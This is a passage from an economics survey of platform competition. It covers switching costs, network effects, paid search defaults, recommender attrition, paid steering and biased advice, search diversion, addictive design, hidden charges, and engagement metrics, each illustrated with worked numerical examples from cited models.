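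Biglaiser and colleagues use the model to interpret several cases. Google launched the social network Google+ in 2011 to compete with Facebook and closed it in 2019. They cite the economist Joshua Gans, who thought Google+ was better than Facebook, but not by enough. Facebook had overtaken Myspace after starting with students at a few American universities. A rival can grow this way in a version of the model where tastes differ, because a group that especially likes it moves first. GitHub, a site where programmers share code, may be easier to leave, since programmers hear about alternatives from news sites and bulletin boards that reach many of them at once. When Microsoft bought GitHub in 2018, the European Commission approved the deal partly because it judged that developers would switch if the service got worse. These cases illustrate the model but don't test it, and Biglaiser and colleagues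 know of no statistical estimate of how large such advantages are. Experiments on collective traps address part of that question by testing whether people want to leave a platform only if others do.

### Can a better rival buy its way in?

Platforms in that model do nothing to attract users. In *Dynamic Competition with Network Externalities*, Halaburda, Jullien and Yehezkel (2013) let platforms compete on price. They call a platform "focal" if people expect everyone to join it whenever that expectation could be correct, and they assume that the platform that wins one period is focal in the next.

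In the social-network example, suppose again that a user costs 2 to serve and that each advert lowers her benefit by 1. If there is only one period, the rival can offer 2 adverts, which gives a lone user 8 − 2 = 6. The focal network can show 5 adverts and still give her 11 − 5 = 6. The network effect protects the worse platform as much as a switching cost of 3 did.

With two periods, the better rival has more to gain from becoming focal. If it were focal in the last period, it could show 11 adverts and earn 9 per user, whereas the old network could earn only 3. If later earnings count nine-tenths as much as present ones, the old network will go down to −0.7 adverts in the first period to keep its position. The rival can beat this with −3.7 adverts, losing 5.7 per user, and more than recover the loss later.

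A rival that can't pay its users can't make this offer. With 0 adverts it is worth 8 to a user who joins alone, and the old network can match that while showing 3 adverts. Being unable to go below zero adverts therefore keeps everyone on the worse platform, whereas in the earlier example it made locked-in users see one more advert.

If competition has no known end, users may stay on a worse platform even when a better one can pay them to switch. Halaburda and colleagues show that when platforms care a great deal about the future, there can be one equilibrium in which the better platform wins and another in which the worse one stays dominant for ever. In the second, the better platform doesn't pay to attract users because it expects the worse one to win them straight back. When the researchers replaced network effects with switching costs and let platforms charge new and existing customers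 different prices, the better platform won in the only equilibrium, provided platforms put enough weight on the future.

### Multi-homing, portability and interoperability

A user who multi-homes, keeping accounts on both platforms, can try the rival without losing touch with people on the old one, so she has less reason to wait. Biglaiser and colleagues find that multi-homing makes a successful move more likely but does not guarantee one, since keeping two accounts takes time and attention. In one version of their model, early movers use both platforms until the new one is large enough, then all drop the old one at once. A new platform can also gain by limiting how many users it accepts, because people who fear being left behind have less reason to delay.

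Data portability reduces the switching cost by letting users take records such as playlists or purchase histories with them. In the two-month advert example with no payments to users, cutting the cost from 3 to 2 would lower the total from 5 adverts to 4. A further cut would change the timing of the adverts but not the total. Portability helps much less with the social network, because a user who exports her photographs still leaves her friends behind.

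With interoperability, users of either network could reach everyone on both. Someone who moved alone would then get 14 instead of 8 before adverts, so the better network could win users one at a time. Farrell and Klemperer think that firms, especially dominant ones, probably choose incompatible systems too often, and they favour public policy that promotes compatibility. They also acknowledge that competition can be fiercer when systems are incompatible, because each firm is competing for the whole market.

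### Paid defaults

A default is the option people get unless they choose another. Google pays browser and phone makers to make its search engine the default, and it paid Apple about $20 billion in 2021. Hovenkamp (2024), in *The Competitive Effects of Search Engine Defaults*, observes that the setting is fairly easy to change, but infers from the size of these payments that many people never change it.

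Hovenkamp models competition between two search engines, where making one the default imposes a switching cost that users incur only if they want the other one. One engine is dominant because its technology is better. Each engine sets a level of advertising, which can also stand for data collection or distorted results. An engine improves as more people use it.

The table applies the simplest version of the model to one set of numbers. Changing the default lowers a user's utility by 0.5, and each unit of advertising lowers it by 1. The dominant engine's technology is worth 1 more to her. The strength of tastes is 2, and an engine with all the users is worth 1 more than the same engine with none.

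| Default engine | Dominant engine's advertising | Smaller engine's advertising | Dominant engine's share | Change in average user's welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 2.4 | 1.6 | 60% | None |
| Dominant | 2.6 | 1.4 | 65% | −0.225 |
| Smaller | 2.2 | 1.8 | 55% | −0.265 |

When the dominant engine is the default, it can show more advertising and still gain users. It has to show less if the smaller engine is the default, but users are even worse off, because most of them prefer the dominant engine and face a switching cost to return to it.

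These results assume that the default applies to everyone. If the smaller engine is the default on only one browser, people on other browsers see less advertising on the dominant engine without facing the switching cost, and users as a whole can gain. Such a deal may also help a new engine survive long enough to compete. But the dominant engine gains more from default status and will outbid the smaller one.

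If engines improve very strongly with use, users can be better off when most of them are on one engine, and making the dominant engine the default can then help them. Whether it does depends on the size of that data advantage and on the nature of the switching cost. A switching cost of 0.5 can represent the effort of spending ten minutes in a settings menu, but someone who never thinks about changing her search engine makes no such effort. Experiments with web-search users can examine this difference.

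### Recommenders whose users leave for good

In the models above, users judge a service and then decide whether to leave, but a recommender affects that decision with every item it shows. *Modeling Attrition in Recommender Systems with Departing Bandits* (Ben-Porat, Cohen and colleagues, 2022) adapts the bandit algorithm to users who may leave for good after a recommendation they dislike. If a user leaves after the algorithm tries an item on her, the loss includes every later click she would have made.

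In one of their examples, a service recommends one of two categories of article, and a user leaves the first time she does not click. The service cannot see which of two types she is:

| Type | Share of users | Chance of clicking on category 1 | Chance of clicking on category 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 40% | 50% | 40% |
| y | 60% | 28% | 39% |

Always recommending category 1 produces an average of 0.633 clicks per user, and always recommending category 2 produces 0.650. The best plan starts with category 2 and switches to category 1 at about the seventh article, because a user who is still clicking by then is somewhat more likely to be type x. The example proves that no fixed choice is best, although the improvement over always recommending category 2 is only about a hundred-thousandth of a click per user.

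The risk of losing users pushes this recommender to serve them well, but in the model the service and its users already want the same thing. The service earns one unit per click, and Ben-Porat and colleagues note that the model would be the same if the reward were the user's own benefit from clicking. The model also has no rival service, so a user who leaves goes without one.

With a small change to the set-up, the service's interests can differ from the user's. Suppose a service earns 1 from each item it shows, and a user stays after each item with probability 0.9. She sees ten items on average, so the service earns 10. It could instead show items that earn 1.5 each but suit her less. If her chance of staying falls to 0.8, she sees five items and the service earns 7.5, so it earns more from the items that suit her. If the chance falls only to 0.88, she sees 8.3 items and the service earns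 12.5, so it earns more from the worse items even though they drive her away sooner.

Daniel Huttenlocher and co-authors modelled a platform that users leave if the content suits them badly and creators leave if their audience is too small. They found that giving each user her best current match can lead to far less engagement in the long run than taking both kinds of departure into account.

For example, suppose eight viewers value creator A's videos at 10 and creator B's at 9. Two others value B's at 10 and A's at 2, and leave if they get less than 5. B stops making videos if fewer than three people watch. If the service shows everyone their favourite, the total value is 100 on the first day. B then quits, the two fans leave because only A's videos remain, and the total falls to 80 a day. If the service instead sends one of A's viewers to B each day, it keeps B and all ten viewers, and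 the total is 99 a day. If the eight viewers take turns, each gives up 1 every eighth day.

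## Models in which sellers and advertisers pay for placement

Most models of users leaving a platform represent bad treatment as extra adverts. A platform can also earn more by steering, which means ranking or recommending something because it pays the platform more, even though it suits the user less. For example, a seller may pay a commission, or an advertiser may pay to appear above the search results.

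### Biased advice without outside payments

A firm can gain from giving bad advice even if nobody pays it to do so. In *Inflated Recommendations*, Peitz and Sobolev (2025) show this for a monopolist that sells one product and advises each customer whether to buy it.

Suppose a shop sells headphones that cost it $75 a pair. Of 100 customers, 46 are flexible and value any pair at $90. The other 54 are picky. The headphones fit half of them, who value a pair at $110, and don't fit the other half, who value it at $30. Picky customers can't tell which half they are in, but the shop can. The shop can't charge picky and flexible customers different prices on its website.

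If the shop charges $90 and gives honest advice, it sells 73 pairs and earns $1,095. The 27 picky customers with a good fit each gain $20. The shop can sell more by also recommending the headphones to 9 of the 27 people they don't fit. A picky customer who receives a recommendation then has a three-in-four chance of a good fit, so she expects the headphones to be worth exactly $90 to her and still buys. The shop sells 82 pairs and earns $1,230. The 9 misled customers lose $60 each, which cancels the gains of the 27 with a good fit.

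Customers in this model know how often the shop's recommendations are false, but not whether their own is false. The bias depends on the shop having both kinds of customer. If everyone were picky, the shop would do best to advise honestly and charge $110.

### Search diversion

Hagiu and Jullien (2007) study platforms that make users take a less direct route to what they want in *Why Do Intermediaries Divert Search?* For example, supermarkets put bread and milk at the back so that shoppers walk past other goods, and fashion magazines make readers look through adverts to find the articles.

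In the model, a platform gives access to two stores. Each user prefers one of them but can't tell which is which, and every visit takes time. The platform first announces how often it will send users straight to their preferred store. Users then decide whether to take part. If the platform diverts a user, she visits the other store first and then her preferred one.

Suppose 100 users each value a visit to their favourite store at $6 and a visit to the other store at $2. The cost of a visit is spread evenly across users from $0 to $10. The platform earns $1 from each visit to a favourite store and $2 from each visit to the other.

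| | No diversion | One user in three diverted |
|---|---|---|
| Users who take part | 60 | 50 |
| Visits to favourite stores | 60 | 50 |
| Visits to other stores | 20 | 30 |
| Platform's revenue | $100 | $110 |

Even without diversion, 20 users visit both stores because they place little value on their time. Diversion drives away ten users but adds ten visits of the kind that pays double. If the two payments were swapped, the same diversion would reduce revenue from $140 to $130.

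In general, let u_H and u_L be the values of the two visits, and r_H and r_L the platform's average revenue from each. F(c) is the share of users whose cost per visit is at most c, and f is its density. Starting from perfect directions, a little diversion pays if

r_L × [F(u_H) − F(u_L)] > r_H × (u_H − u_L) × f(u_H).

The left side is the revenue from extra visits by users who would have stopped at their favourite store. The right side is the revenue lost from users who no longer take part. When costs are evenly spread, as in the example, the condition reduces to r_L > r_H.

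Hagiu and Jullien also find that a platform that charges every store the same fee may divert users to the less popular one to keep it from leaving. Another motive is that diversion can lower prices, because a store that receives more visitors who prefer its competitor has to charge less to sell to them. The lower prices then compensate users for part of the time they lose.

### When a rival reduces diversion

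Hagiu and Jullien (2013), in *Search Diversion and Platform Competition*, add a second platform. Each offers content that users want and adverts that they don't, and chooses the share x of users who must see an advert first. The order of moves is:

1. Both platforms commit publicly to x.
2. They set the fee that an advertiser pays each time a user sees its advert.
3. The advertiser decides whether to join.
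4. Users see x and choose a platform.
5. Users learn how much their attention costs them that day, and decide whether to go on to the content.

Let R(x) be a platform's revenue per user and V(x) the value that a user expects from it. Users' tastes lie along a Hotelling line, as in the earlier advert example, with strength τ. If the rival chooses y, and the platforms are close enough to compete, each platform's profit is

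R(x) × [1/2 + (V(x) − V(y))/(2τ)].

Suppose an article is worth 6 cents to a reader, and looking at any item costs her between 0 and 12 cents of attention, with every cost equally likely. A news site earns half a cent when she sees the article and 2 cents when she sees an advert. The model then gives these shares of readers who meet an advert first:

| Strength of tastes, τ | One site | Two sites |
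|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 100% | 0% |
| 0.75 | 100% | 20% |
| 1.00 | 50% | 50% |
| 1.25 | 50% | 100% |
| 2.00 | 50% | 50% |

When readers see the sites as close substitutes, competition eliminates diversion, whereas a monopolist diverts every reader because it loses none by doing so. At τ = 1.25, where the sites are less alike, competing sites divert readers more than a monopolist does. The monopolist now serves only 80 per cent of readers, and those at the edge leave if it treats them slightly worse. Two competing sites together serve the whole market, and a reader in the middle dislikes both enough that she is less likely to switch over a small difference in treatment. Each site therefore earns more from the readers it has by diverting them. At τ = 2 the sites are so different that they no longer compete.

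More diversion can leave readers better off on average. At τ = 1.25 the reader best suited to the original site gets 0.75 cents of value instead of 1. But the second site suits other readers better, and the average gain across all readers rises from 0.40 to 0.44 cents.

The platforms can also compete for an advertiser that will use only one of them. If users join both platforms, diversion stays at the monopoly level, and the advertiser keeps more of the profit.

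### How many users have to notice

These results hold only if users know before they join how often a platform will divert them, for instance from reviews. Hagiu and Jullien note that if a platform could divert users more often after they had joined, it would divert all of them, and users would expect that. In practice, some users may notice the diversion while others don't.

Suppose a shopping site shows each of 100 users one of two kettles. It earns $4 per sale of the better kettle and $6 per sale of the worse one, whose maker adds a $2 commission. A share n of users can tell when the site shows them the worse kettle. With no rival site, half of those users buy it anyway because they need a kettle, and the other half buy nothing. Showing everyone the worse kettle earns $600 × (1 − n/2), and showing everyone the better one earns $400. The site therefore earns more from the worse kettle only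 if fewer than two-thirds of users notice.

Now suppose an identical site enters and each has 50 users. Anyone who notices steering moves to the other site if it is honest. Against an honest rival, steering earns $300 × (1 − n) and honesty earns $200, so honesty earns more once n exceeds one-third. Against a rival that steers, an honest site gains the rival's users who notice and earns $200 × (1 + n), while a site that steers earns $300 × (1 − n/2). Honesty then earns more once n exceeds two-sevenths, or about 29 per cent.

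| Share who notice | One site | Two sites |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | Steers | Both steer |
| 30% | Steers | One steers and the other is honest |
| 40% | Steers | Both are honest |
| 70% | Honest | Both are honest |

Entry by a second site halves the share of users who must notice steering for honesty to be more profitable, but it changes nothing if only a fifth of them notice. The kettle-maker can also respond by raising its commission. Suppose 40 per cent of users notice and the commission rises from $2 to $4. If its rival is honest, a site earns $240 by steering and $200 by being honest. If its rival steers, it earns $320 by steering and $280 by being honest. Both sites therefore go back to steering.

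### Sellers who compete for recommendations

The seller of the better product could offer a commission too. *Competition through Commissions and Kickbacks* (Inderst and Ottaviani, 2011) models rival sellers who pay an adviser, such as a doctor or a financial broker. The adviser cares about both the commission and whether the product suits the client. A higher commission therefore wins the recommendation when the products suit the client about equally well, much as a price cut wins customers who are nearly indifferent between two shops.

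If both sellers pay the same commission, the adviser has no reason to favour either. If one has lower costs, it can afford to pay more. Suppose a client slightly prefers product A, by $5, but product B costs $20 less to supply. If B's commission leads the adviser to recommend B, the total gain rises by $15, so the commission has improved the advice by the widest measure of welfare. The client is still $5 worse off unless B is also cheaper to buy.

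The form of payment also affects advice. *When Liability is Not Enough* (2022) examines bonuses, which depend on how many clients an adviser sends to one seller. An adviser one sale short of a bonus has a reason to recommend that seller to the next client, whatever the client needs. Bonuses can therefore bias advice even when the sellers are identical and offer the same terms.

A recommendation also changes what sellers do afterwards. De Cornière and Taylor (2019), in *A model of biased intermediation*, call sellers' and users' interests congruent if a change that earns a seller more from each customer also benefits the customer, and conflicting if it doesn't.

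Price is the standard source of conflict. Suppose two insurers each have 50 customers and earn $10 on each. An insurer that raised its price by $2 would lose ten customers, and its profit would fall from $500 to $480. If a comparison site favours one insurer and that insurer then has 80 customers, it would still lose ten from the same increase, but its profit would rise from $800 to $840. The favoured insurer charges more, so users get a worse deal from the company the site recommends.

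Interests can be congruent when sellers compete on quality. Suppose two video-makers each have 50 viewers, and either could spend $30 on a better video that earns an extra 50 cents of advertising per viewer. With 50 viewers the improvement brings in only $25, so neither makes it. If the platform steers 30 viewers from one video-maker to the other, the favoured one has 80 viewers and the improvement brings in $40, so it is worth paying for. If all 80 viewers gain $1 each from the better video, and the 30 who were redirected lose $1 each because the favoured video-maker suits them less, viewers gain $50 in total. De Cornière and Taylor find that bias can benefit users when interests are congruent but harms them when interests conflict.

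### Platforms paid by advertisers

Choi and Jeon (2022), in *Platform Design Biases in Ad-Funded Two-Sided Markets*, consider design choices that help advertisers and hurt users, or the reverse. Collecting more personal data is one example, since it makes adverts better targeted at a cost to privacy. Suppose a service is worth u to each user, and each user is worth β to advertisers. The platform keeps a share k of β, and D(u) people join when the service is free. Its profit is then

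D(u) × k × β.

As in Spence's account of the marginal customer, gains to people who would have joined anyway bring the platform nothing.

For example, suppose ten people join for every $1 of value the service offers them, and the platform keeps half of what advertisers gain. With little tracking, u is $8 and β is $6. With heavy tracking, u is $5 and β is $10.

| Design | Users | Platform's profit | Users' total gain |
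|---|---|---|---|
| Little tracking, free | 80 | $240.00 | $320.00 |
| Heavy tracking, free | 50 | $250.00 | $125.00 |
| Little tracking, $2.50 fee | 55 | $302.50 | $151.25 |

A monopoly platform that charges users nothing chooses heavy tracking and gains $10, while its users lose $195. If it can charge users a fee, it prefers little tracking, because it can collect some of the value users get from less tracking. Choi and Jeon prove that a platform that can set any price gives users' interests more weight than would be best for everyone combined, unless it keeps all of the advertisers' gain.

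Competition can correct the bias of a free service. When two free platforms share all the users along a Hotelling line, each is willing to give up as much as β/τ of advertisers' gain per user to make its service $1 better for users. If β is $10 and τ is 2, each will give up as much as $5, although the total gain would be largest if the limit were $1. If β is still $10 but τ is above 10, competition is too weak to correct the bias, and both platforms still favour advertisers.

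Choi and Jeon expect a free platform to favour users while it faces strong rivals, and to favour advertisers once it dominates. They find this pattern in Dina Srinivasan's history of Facebook. The company promised more privacy when it was competing with Myspace and offered less after its main rivals had gone. But other things also changed in those years, so one company's history can't show that the loss of rivals caused the shift.

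Dominance over advertisers can have the opposite effect, because a platform that controls the supply of adverts may show fewer of them to keep their price high, much as any monopolist restricts output.

### Disclosure, subscription fees and bans on paid ranking

In the kettle example, if a label saying that a maker has paid raises the share of users who notice from 20 to 40 per cent, two rival sites stop steering. A single site continues, because it still earns $480 by steering and would earn only $400 by recommending honestly. Inderst and Ottaviani warn that mandatory disclosure can discourage useful commissions, such as those that direct clients to a lower-cost seller, as well as harmful ones. In an interview with Kellogg Insight, one of them called disclosure good policy where a broker's future reputation doesn't matter. They think that reputation usually does matter and already limits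 bad advice.

Subscription fees let a platform profit from making its service more valuable to users. In the news example, neither a single site nor two competing sites would divert readers if they could charge for access. With τ = 0.5, a monopolist would charge 1 cent, and two rivals would each charge 0.25 cents. Hagiu and Jullien prove that when platforms can charge fees, competition changes the fee but not the amount of diversion. They also find that a platform that pays users to join diverts them more, because it has to recover the payment.

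A platform that charges its users fees can still have reasons to steer them. Gambato and Sandrini (2023) model a streaming service that charges subscribers and pays royalties according to what they watch. When programmes differ in quality, and so in royalties, the service steers subscribers to those with the lowest royalties. This hurts subscribers and gives the better producer less reason to improve its work.

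A ban on paid ranking would remove the $2 commission on the worse kettle, so the site would no longer have a reason to steer buyers toward it. But when interests are congruent, a ban can also remove a benefit, because the video-maker with 50 viewers would no longer improve its video. Less biased advice may also raise prices. Alcalde and Vial (2020), in *Intermediary Commissions in a Regulated Market with Heterogeneous Customers*, studied a retirement market after two reforms narrowed the gap between commissions on different products. In their model, more customers follow advice when it is less biased, which makes demand less sensitive to price and leads sellers to charge more.

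A ban on payments wouldn't affect the headphone shop either, because it receives none. A regulator could instead forbid the shop to recommend headphones that don't fit. Suppose the shop can also sell by telephone, without giving advice, and that each customer would pay $10 to avoid the inconvenience of buying this way. Under the rule, the shop would make its largest profit, $1,175, by charging picky customers $110 online and flexible ones $80 by telephone. The rule would prevent 9 sales that each waste $45, a total of $405, but it would also make 46 flexible customers bear the $10 inconvenience, which wastes $460. Peitz and Sobolev find that requiring fully honest recommendations produces the best possible outcome in some markets and makes the outcome worse in others.

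## Models of competition for attention and of users' mistakes

Many platforms earn money from the time people spend on them, whatever they watch. Such a platform can earn more, without any payment from a seller, by choosing a design that keeps people on it longer. Some of these designs also improve the service, but others, such as intrusive notifications or an endless feed, may make it worse. Ichihashi and Kim (2022), in *Addictive Platforms*, ask whether competition discourages the designs that make the service worse.

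### Addictiveness as a design choice

In their model, each platform chooses a level of addictiveness, d. A higher d makes the service worth less to a user who joins, but makes each further minute there more attractive to her. The user sees every platform's d, joins as many platforms as she likes, and then divides her time among them. If she spends time a_k on platform k, she gets u(a_k, d_k) from it. Her time also has a cost C, because she could do other things with it, and she has at most A to give. She therefore maximises

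Σ u(a_k, d_k) − C(Σ a_k), subject to Σ a_k ≤ A.

Each platform's revenue is the time she spends on it.

The model applies to a person who knows that an app will keep pulling her back and can avoid this only by not installing it, but not to someone who can install the app and use it sparingly. It also covers a platform that demands personal data at sign-up. This demand discourages people from joining, but the platform can use the data to personalise its service, which gives those who do join more reason to stay.

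Competition affects d in two opposite ways. A user with two services loses less by dropping one, so each must remain worth joining, which pushes d down. But each platform can also take time from the other by being harder to stop using, which pushes d up. Economists call this business stealing, meaning that a firm gains from a rival without increasing the total.

Each platform raises d until the user is indifferent between keeping it and dropping it. With two platforms, the equilibrium condition is

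2u(a₂, d) − C(2a₂) = u(a₁, d) − C(a₁),

where a₂ is the time she spends on each platform if she uses both, and a₁ is the time she spends if she uses only one. A platform with a higher d would lose her, and one with a lower d would get less of her time.

### One user with half an hour or an hour

Ichihashi and Kim illustrate the model with u(a, d) = 1 − exp(−(a − d)) and C = 0.5a. If time is in hours, the user has to spend d hours on a platform before she gets any value from it.

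Suppose first that she has half an hour. On a single platform with d = 0 she would like to spend ln 2 hours, or about 42 minutes, so she already uses the full half hour. The monopolist can't gain by raising d, so it leaves d at 0. Her surplus is 1 − exp(−0.5) − 0.25, or about 0.143.

With two rivals at d = 0, she would spend 15 minutes on each. If one of them raised d to 0.05, she would give it 16.5 minutes and the other 13.5, so d = 0 is not an equilibrium. Both raise d until

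2[1 − exp(−(0.25 − d))] − 0.25 = 1 − exp(−(0.5 − d)) − 0.25.

This gives d ≈ 0.050. She still spends 15 minutes on each platform, so neither has gained any time, but her surplus has fallen to about 0.112.

If she has a full hour, the monopolist can get more of her time by raising d. It does so until she wants to stay for the whole hour, which happens when d + ln 2 = 1, or d ≈ 0.307. Her surplus is then 0. With two rivals, a user who kept only one platform would spend d + ln 2 hours on it, so the condition becomes

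2[1 − exp(−(0.5 − d))] − 0.5 = 0.5 − 0.5(d + ln 2).

The solution is d ≈ 0.163, which leaves her a surplus of about 0.072. Competition therefore hurts her when she has half an hour and helps her when she has an hour. The effect switches from harm to benefit at about 49 minutes.

This comparison mixes the effect of competition with that of variety, because a second platform adds both. To separate them, Ichihashi and Kim compare the two rivals with two platforms under one owner, where the user must take both or neither. The table adds that case and another in which two rivals charge a fixed fee and earn nothing from her time.

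| Market | d with half an hour | Surplus with half an hour | d with an hour | Surplus with an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One free platform | 0 | 0.143 | 0.307 | 0 |
| Two free rivals | 0.050 | 0.112 | 0.163 | 0.072 |
| Two free platforms, one owner | 0 | 0.192 | 0 | 0.287 |
| Two rivals that charge a fee | 0 | 0.095 | 0 | 0.020 |

With variety held equal, competition hurts the user in both cases. A single owner gains nothing by moving her time from one of its platforms to the other, and she would fill the hour even at d = 0, so it has no reason to raise d. If she had two hours, the single owner would raise d too, and she would be left with nothing under either competition or single ownership.

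### What the result depends on

When half an hour of the user's time is at stake, the monopolist earns the same at any d between 0 and about 0.21. Ichihashi and Kim assume it picks the d in this range that is best for her. If it picked the one that is worst for her, she would gain nothing from the platform, and competition would help her.

Ichihashi and Kim drop this assumption in a version of the model where addictiveness costs money to design. The monopolist then has a reason to set addictiveness, d, to 0, because a higher d would cost money without bringing in extra time. Rival platforms still pay for addictiveness to take time from each other. If the cost is high enough, they choose more of it than a single owner would, however much time the user has. The rivals would all earn more if they agreed on a limit, and Ichihashi and Kim suggest that platforms might jointly let users hide "likes"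 or switch off endless scrolling.

The harm also requires multi-homing. If the user could join only one platform, two rivals would both choose d = 0, because the better one to join would get all her time. Her surplus would then be 0.143 with half an hour and 0.153 with an hour. In the models of leaving, keeping accounts on two platforms made it easier to move to a better one. Here it also lets a platform take her time even if she would not choose it as her only platform.

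Some features make a service both better and more engaging, as a clearer picture might. In Ichihashi and Kim's model, platforms that compete on such features always provide higher quality than a single owner would. The effect of competition therefore depends on which features platforms can most easily add, and the model doesn't show how common each kind is.

A regulator could limit the time people spend on platforms. In the example with an hour and one platform, a limit of about 42 minutes would reduce d to 0 and raise the user's surplus from 0 to 0.153. With two rivals, a limit of half an hour in total would raise her surplus from 0.072 to 0.112, but no limit on total time would stop the platforms from taking time from each other. A separate limit of half an hour on each platform would stop this and raise her surplus to 0.287. People have little reason to adopt such limits on their own,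 because one person's restraint doesn't change how platforms design their services for everyone.

Platforms that charge a fixed fee choose not to be addictive (d = 0), yet the user in the example is worse off with them than with free rivals, because each can charge her the full value it adds when she already has the other. When platforms are free and addictive, the time she saves by dropping one is worth more on the other, so each has to leave her with more surplus to keep her. Ichihashi and Kim prove that free rivals are better for her whenever her total time on platforms is fixed. A monopolist that charges a fee takes her whole surplus.

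The model has one representative user and no network effects. It proves that competition for attention can make a service worse, but it doesn't estimate how many people have so little spare time that platforms gain more of it mostly by taking it from each other.

### Charges that rivals do not expose

Users in Ichihashi and Kim's model know what they are joining. In *Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets*, Gabaix and Laibson (2006) study customers who overlook part of the price, and ask why no rival points it out.

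In Gabaix and Laibson's example, a hotel room costs $100 to supply. Guests who haven't thought about extras such as parking and telephone calls end up paying $20 for them. The extras cost the hotel nothing, so competition pushes the advertised price of the room down to $80. A rival could charge $100, include the extras and warn everyone about the first hotel's charges. But a guest who hears the warning can avoid those charges, for instance by bringing a mobile phone and taking taxis. If this costs her $10 in inconvenience, the first hotel costs her $90, and she stays there. She has used the rival's warning to get a better deal from its competitor, an effect Gabaix and Laibson call the "curse of debiasing".

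Their general condition compares three quantities. Let α be the share of customers who overlook the extra charge, e the cost of avoiding it, and p̄ the highest charge a firm can impose. Hidden charges can survive competition if

α > e/p̄.

In the hotel example, this means more than half the guests must overlook the charges. If 60 per cent do, and competition removes all profit, the room costs $88. Unwary guests pay $108 in total. Alert guests pay $88 and bear inconvenience worth $10, which leaves them $2 better off than at the honest hotel. If only 40 per cent overlook the charges, the room costs $92 and the total for alert guests, including inconvenience, is $102, so the honest hotel could attract them.

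If all guests were alert, they would assume the worst of any hotel that did not publish its charges, so every hotel would publish them. Such awareness can be rare. Gabaix and Laibson cite a finding by Hall that only 3 per cent of printer owners said they had known the cost of printing when they bought the printer.

Competition at least returns some of the hidden charges to guests through a cheaper room. A free app can't easily do the same, because its visible price is already zero. Heidhues, Kőszegi and Murooka (2017), in *Inferior Products and Profitable Deception*, add a floor of this kind to the model. Suppose a firm with a share s of customers faces a lowest possible visible price f, a hidden charge a and a cost c per customer. The product is worth v to each customer, and her best alternative is worth u. The firm keeps quiet if

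s(f + a − c) ≥ v − u − c.

The left side is the firm's profit per potential customer when the charge stays hidden. The right side is the most it could earn by revealing all firms' charges and winning the whole market.

For example, suppose 100 people each value a free service at $3.50 and have no other use for their money. The service costs $2 a person to run and takes $6 from each in ways they don't anticipate. Two equal rivals earn $200 each if neither reveals these charges. A firm that revealed them could win everyone at a total price of $3.50, but would earn only $150, so neither does. With three rivals, each earns only $133 by hiding the charges, so one of them reveals them. Competition then brings the total price down to $2. Each user therefore gains $1.50 when there are three firms, instead of losing $2.50 when there are two.

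Now suppose the service is worth only $1. Nobody who knew the full price would pay enough to cover the cost of the service, so no firm can gain by revealing that price. The charges stay hidden no matter how many rivals enter.

Informed users may not protect the others either. In the $3.50 example with two rivals, a firm would reveal the hidden charges if more than a quarter of users already knew about them. But suppose there is also a better, openly priced service that is worth $5 and sells at its cost of $2. Informed users choose it and gain $3. Unwary users prefer the free service because they expect to gain $3.50. If a firm revealed the hidden charges, these users would switch to the better service, which earns no profit for anyone, so firms no longer have a reason to reveal them.

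Heidhues and colleagues apply this argument to mutual funds, where investors tend to notice an entry charge and overlook the annual fee. Vanguard, known for cheap funds that track the market, has tried for decades to teach investors about fees. Its margins are thin, so it gains little from each person it persuades. In 1999 it managed $442 billion and spent $8 million on advertising, about as much as a fund company a hundredth of its size. These figures fit the model, although a company that competes on low costs has other reasons to advertise little.

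Competing firms have more reason to correct customers who underestimate a product than customers who overestimate it. Heidhues and colleagues show that if people are unaware of an extra that is worth at least what it costs them, some firm will always tell them about it.

For a recommender, the equivalent of the hidden charge could be an evening of use that the user later regrets. These models would apply only if she failed to foresee the regret and a rival's warning would make her wary of similar services, including the rival's own.

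### Engagement and considered preference

A platform may want to serve its users well and still misjudge what they want. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) model a platform that aims only for the user's welfare but can observe only how long she stays. They compare it to a party host who refills a bowl of potato chips because a guest has emptied it, when the guest may have hoped that somebody would take the bowl away.

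In the model, a user looks at one item after another. Each is worth v to her considered self while she is still interested, and the time it takes is worth W elsewhere. After each item she remains interested with probability q. But with probability p an item also appeals to her impulses, and she goes on to the next without deciding to. On average, a visit has

1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p) items,

and its net value to her is

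(v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

The first term in each formula covers the items she wanted, and the second covers those she looked at after she had lost interest. She knows from experience what a visit is worth on average, and stays away if its net value is negative.

Suppose v is 3, W is 1 and q is 0.8, so that she wants five items.

| Chance that an item pulls her on | Items per visit | Net value of a visit |
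|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5 | 10 |
| 50% | 6 | 9 |
| 80% | 9 | 6 |
| 90% | 14 | 1 |
| 92% | 0 (she stays away) | 0 |

A platform that tested one version after another would see the user's visits grow longer until she suddenly quit. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when a platform can change only p, the value that produces the longest visits gives her no net benefit. Her ability to quit protects her in this example, but only from being worse off than if she had never come.

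They do not model a rival. If she had time for only one visit and another platform offered visits worth 6, she would leave the first platform once p rose above 80 per cent. A good rival would therefore protect much more of her welfare than the option of visiting no platform.

A longer visit can be worth less to a user even when impulses play no part. Suppose a single clear instructional video would be enough, but the platform offers a long series in which each part is worth less. If v falls to 1.5 and q rises to 0.9, she watches ten items instead of five, and the visit is worth 5 to her instead of 10.

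Items that tempt the user may also be better, so impulsive appeal isn't always bad for her. If v rises steadily from 3 to 4 as p goes from 0 to 1, she does best when p is about 0.55, where a visit is worth 11.5.

Engagement is a good guide to what benefits a user when no item has much impulsive appeal and all items are about equally valuable. Kleinberg and colleagues show that maximising engagement can then do her only limited harm. If no item's impulsive appeal (p) exceeds 5 per cent, every item's value is within 0.1 of 3, and the best selection would hold her for five items, then maximising engagement reduces her total benefit of roughly 10 by at most about 1.2. Experiments on digital addiction and toxic content can test how far real services are from this case.

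A platform can also measure total viewing, which may fall even as visits get longer. Suppose a second user is like the first, except that her time is worth 2 per item. When p is 0, both users visit and each looks at five items. When p is 80 per cent, the first looks at nine and the second stays away. The average visit has grown from five items to nine, but total viewing has fallen from ten to nine. A platform that averages over active users would take this for success, while one that counts everyone's viewing, including that of people who have stopped coming, would notice the problem.

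It can also help to survey people, for instance about how long they had meant to stay. Kleinberg and colleagues also suggest watching what happens when a service proposes a break. If many people leave, they were probably staying on impulse.

### Reputation and repeat use

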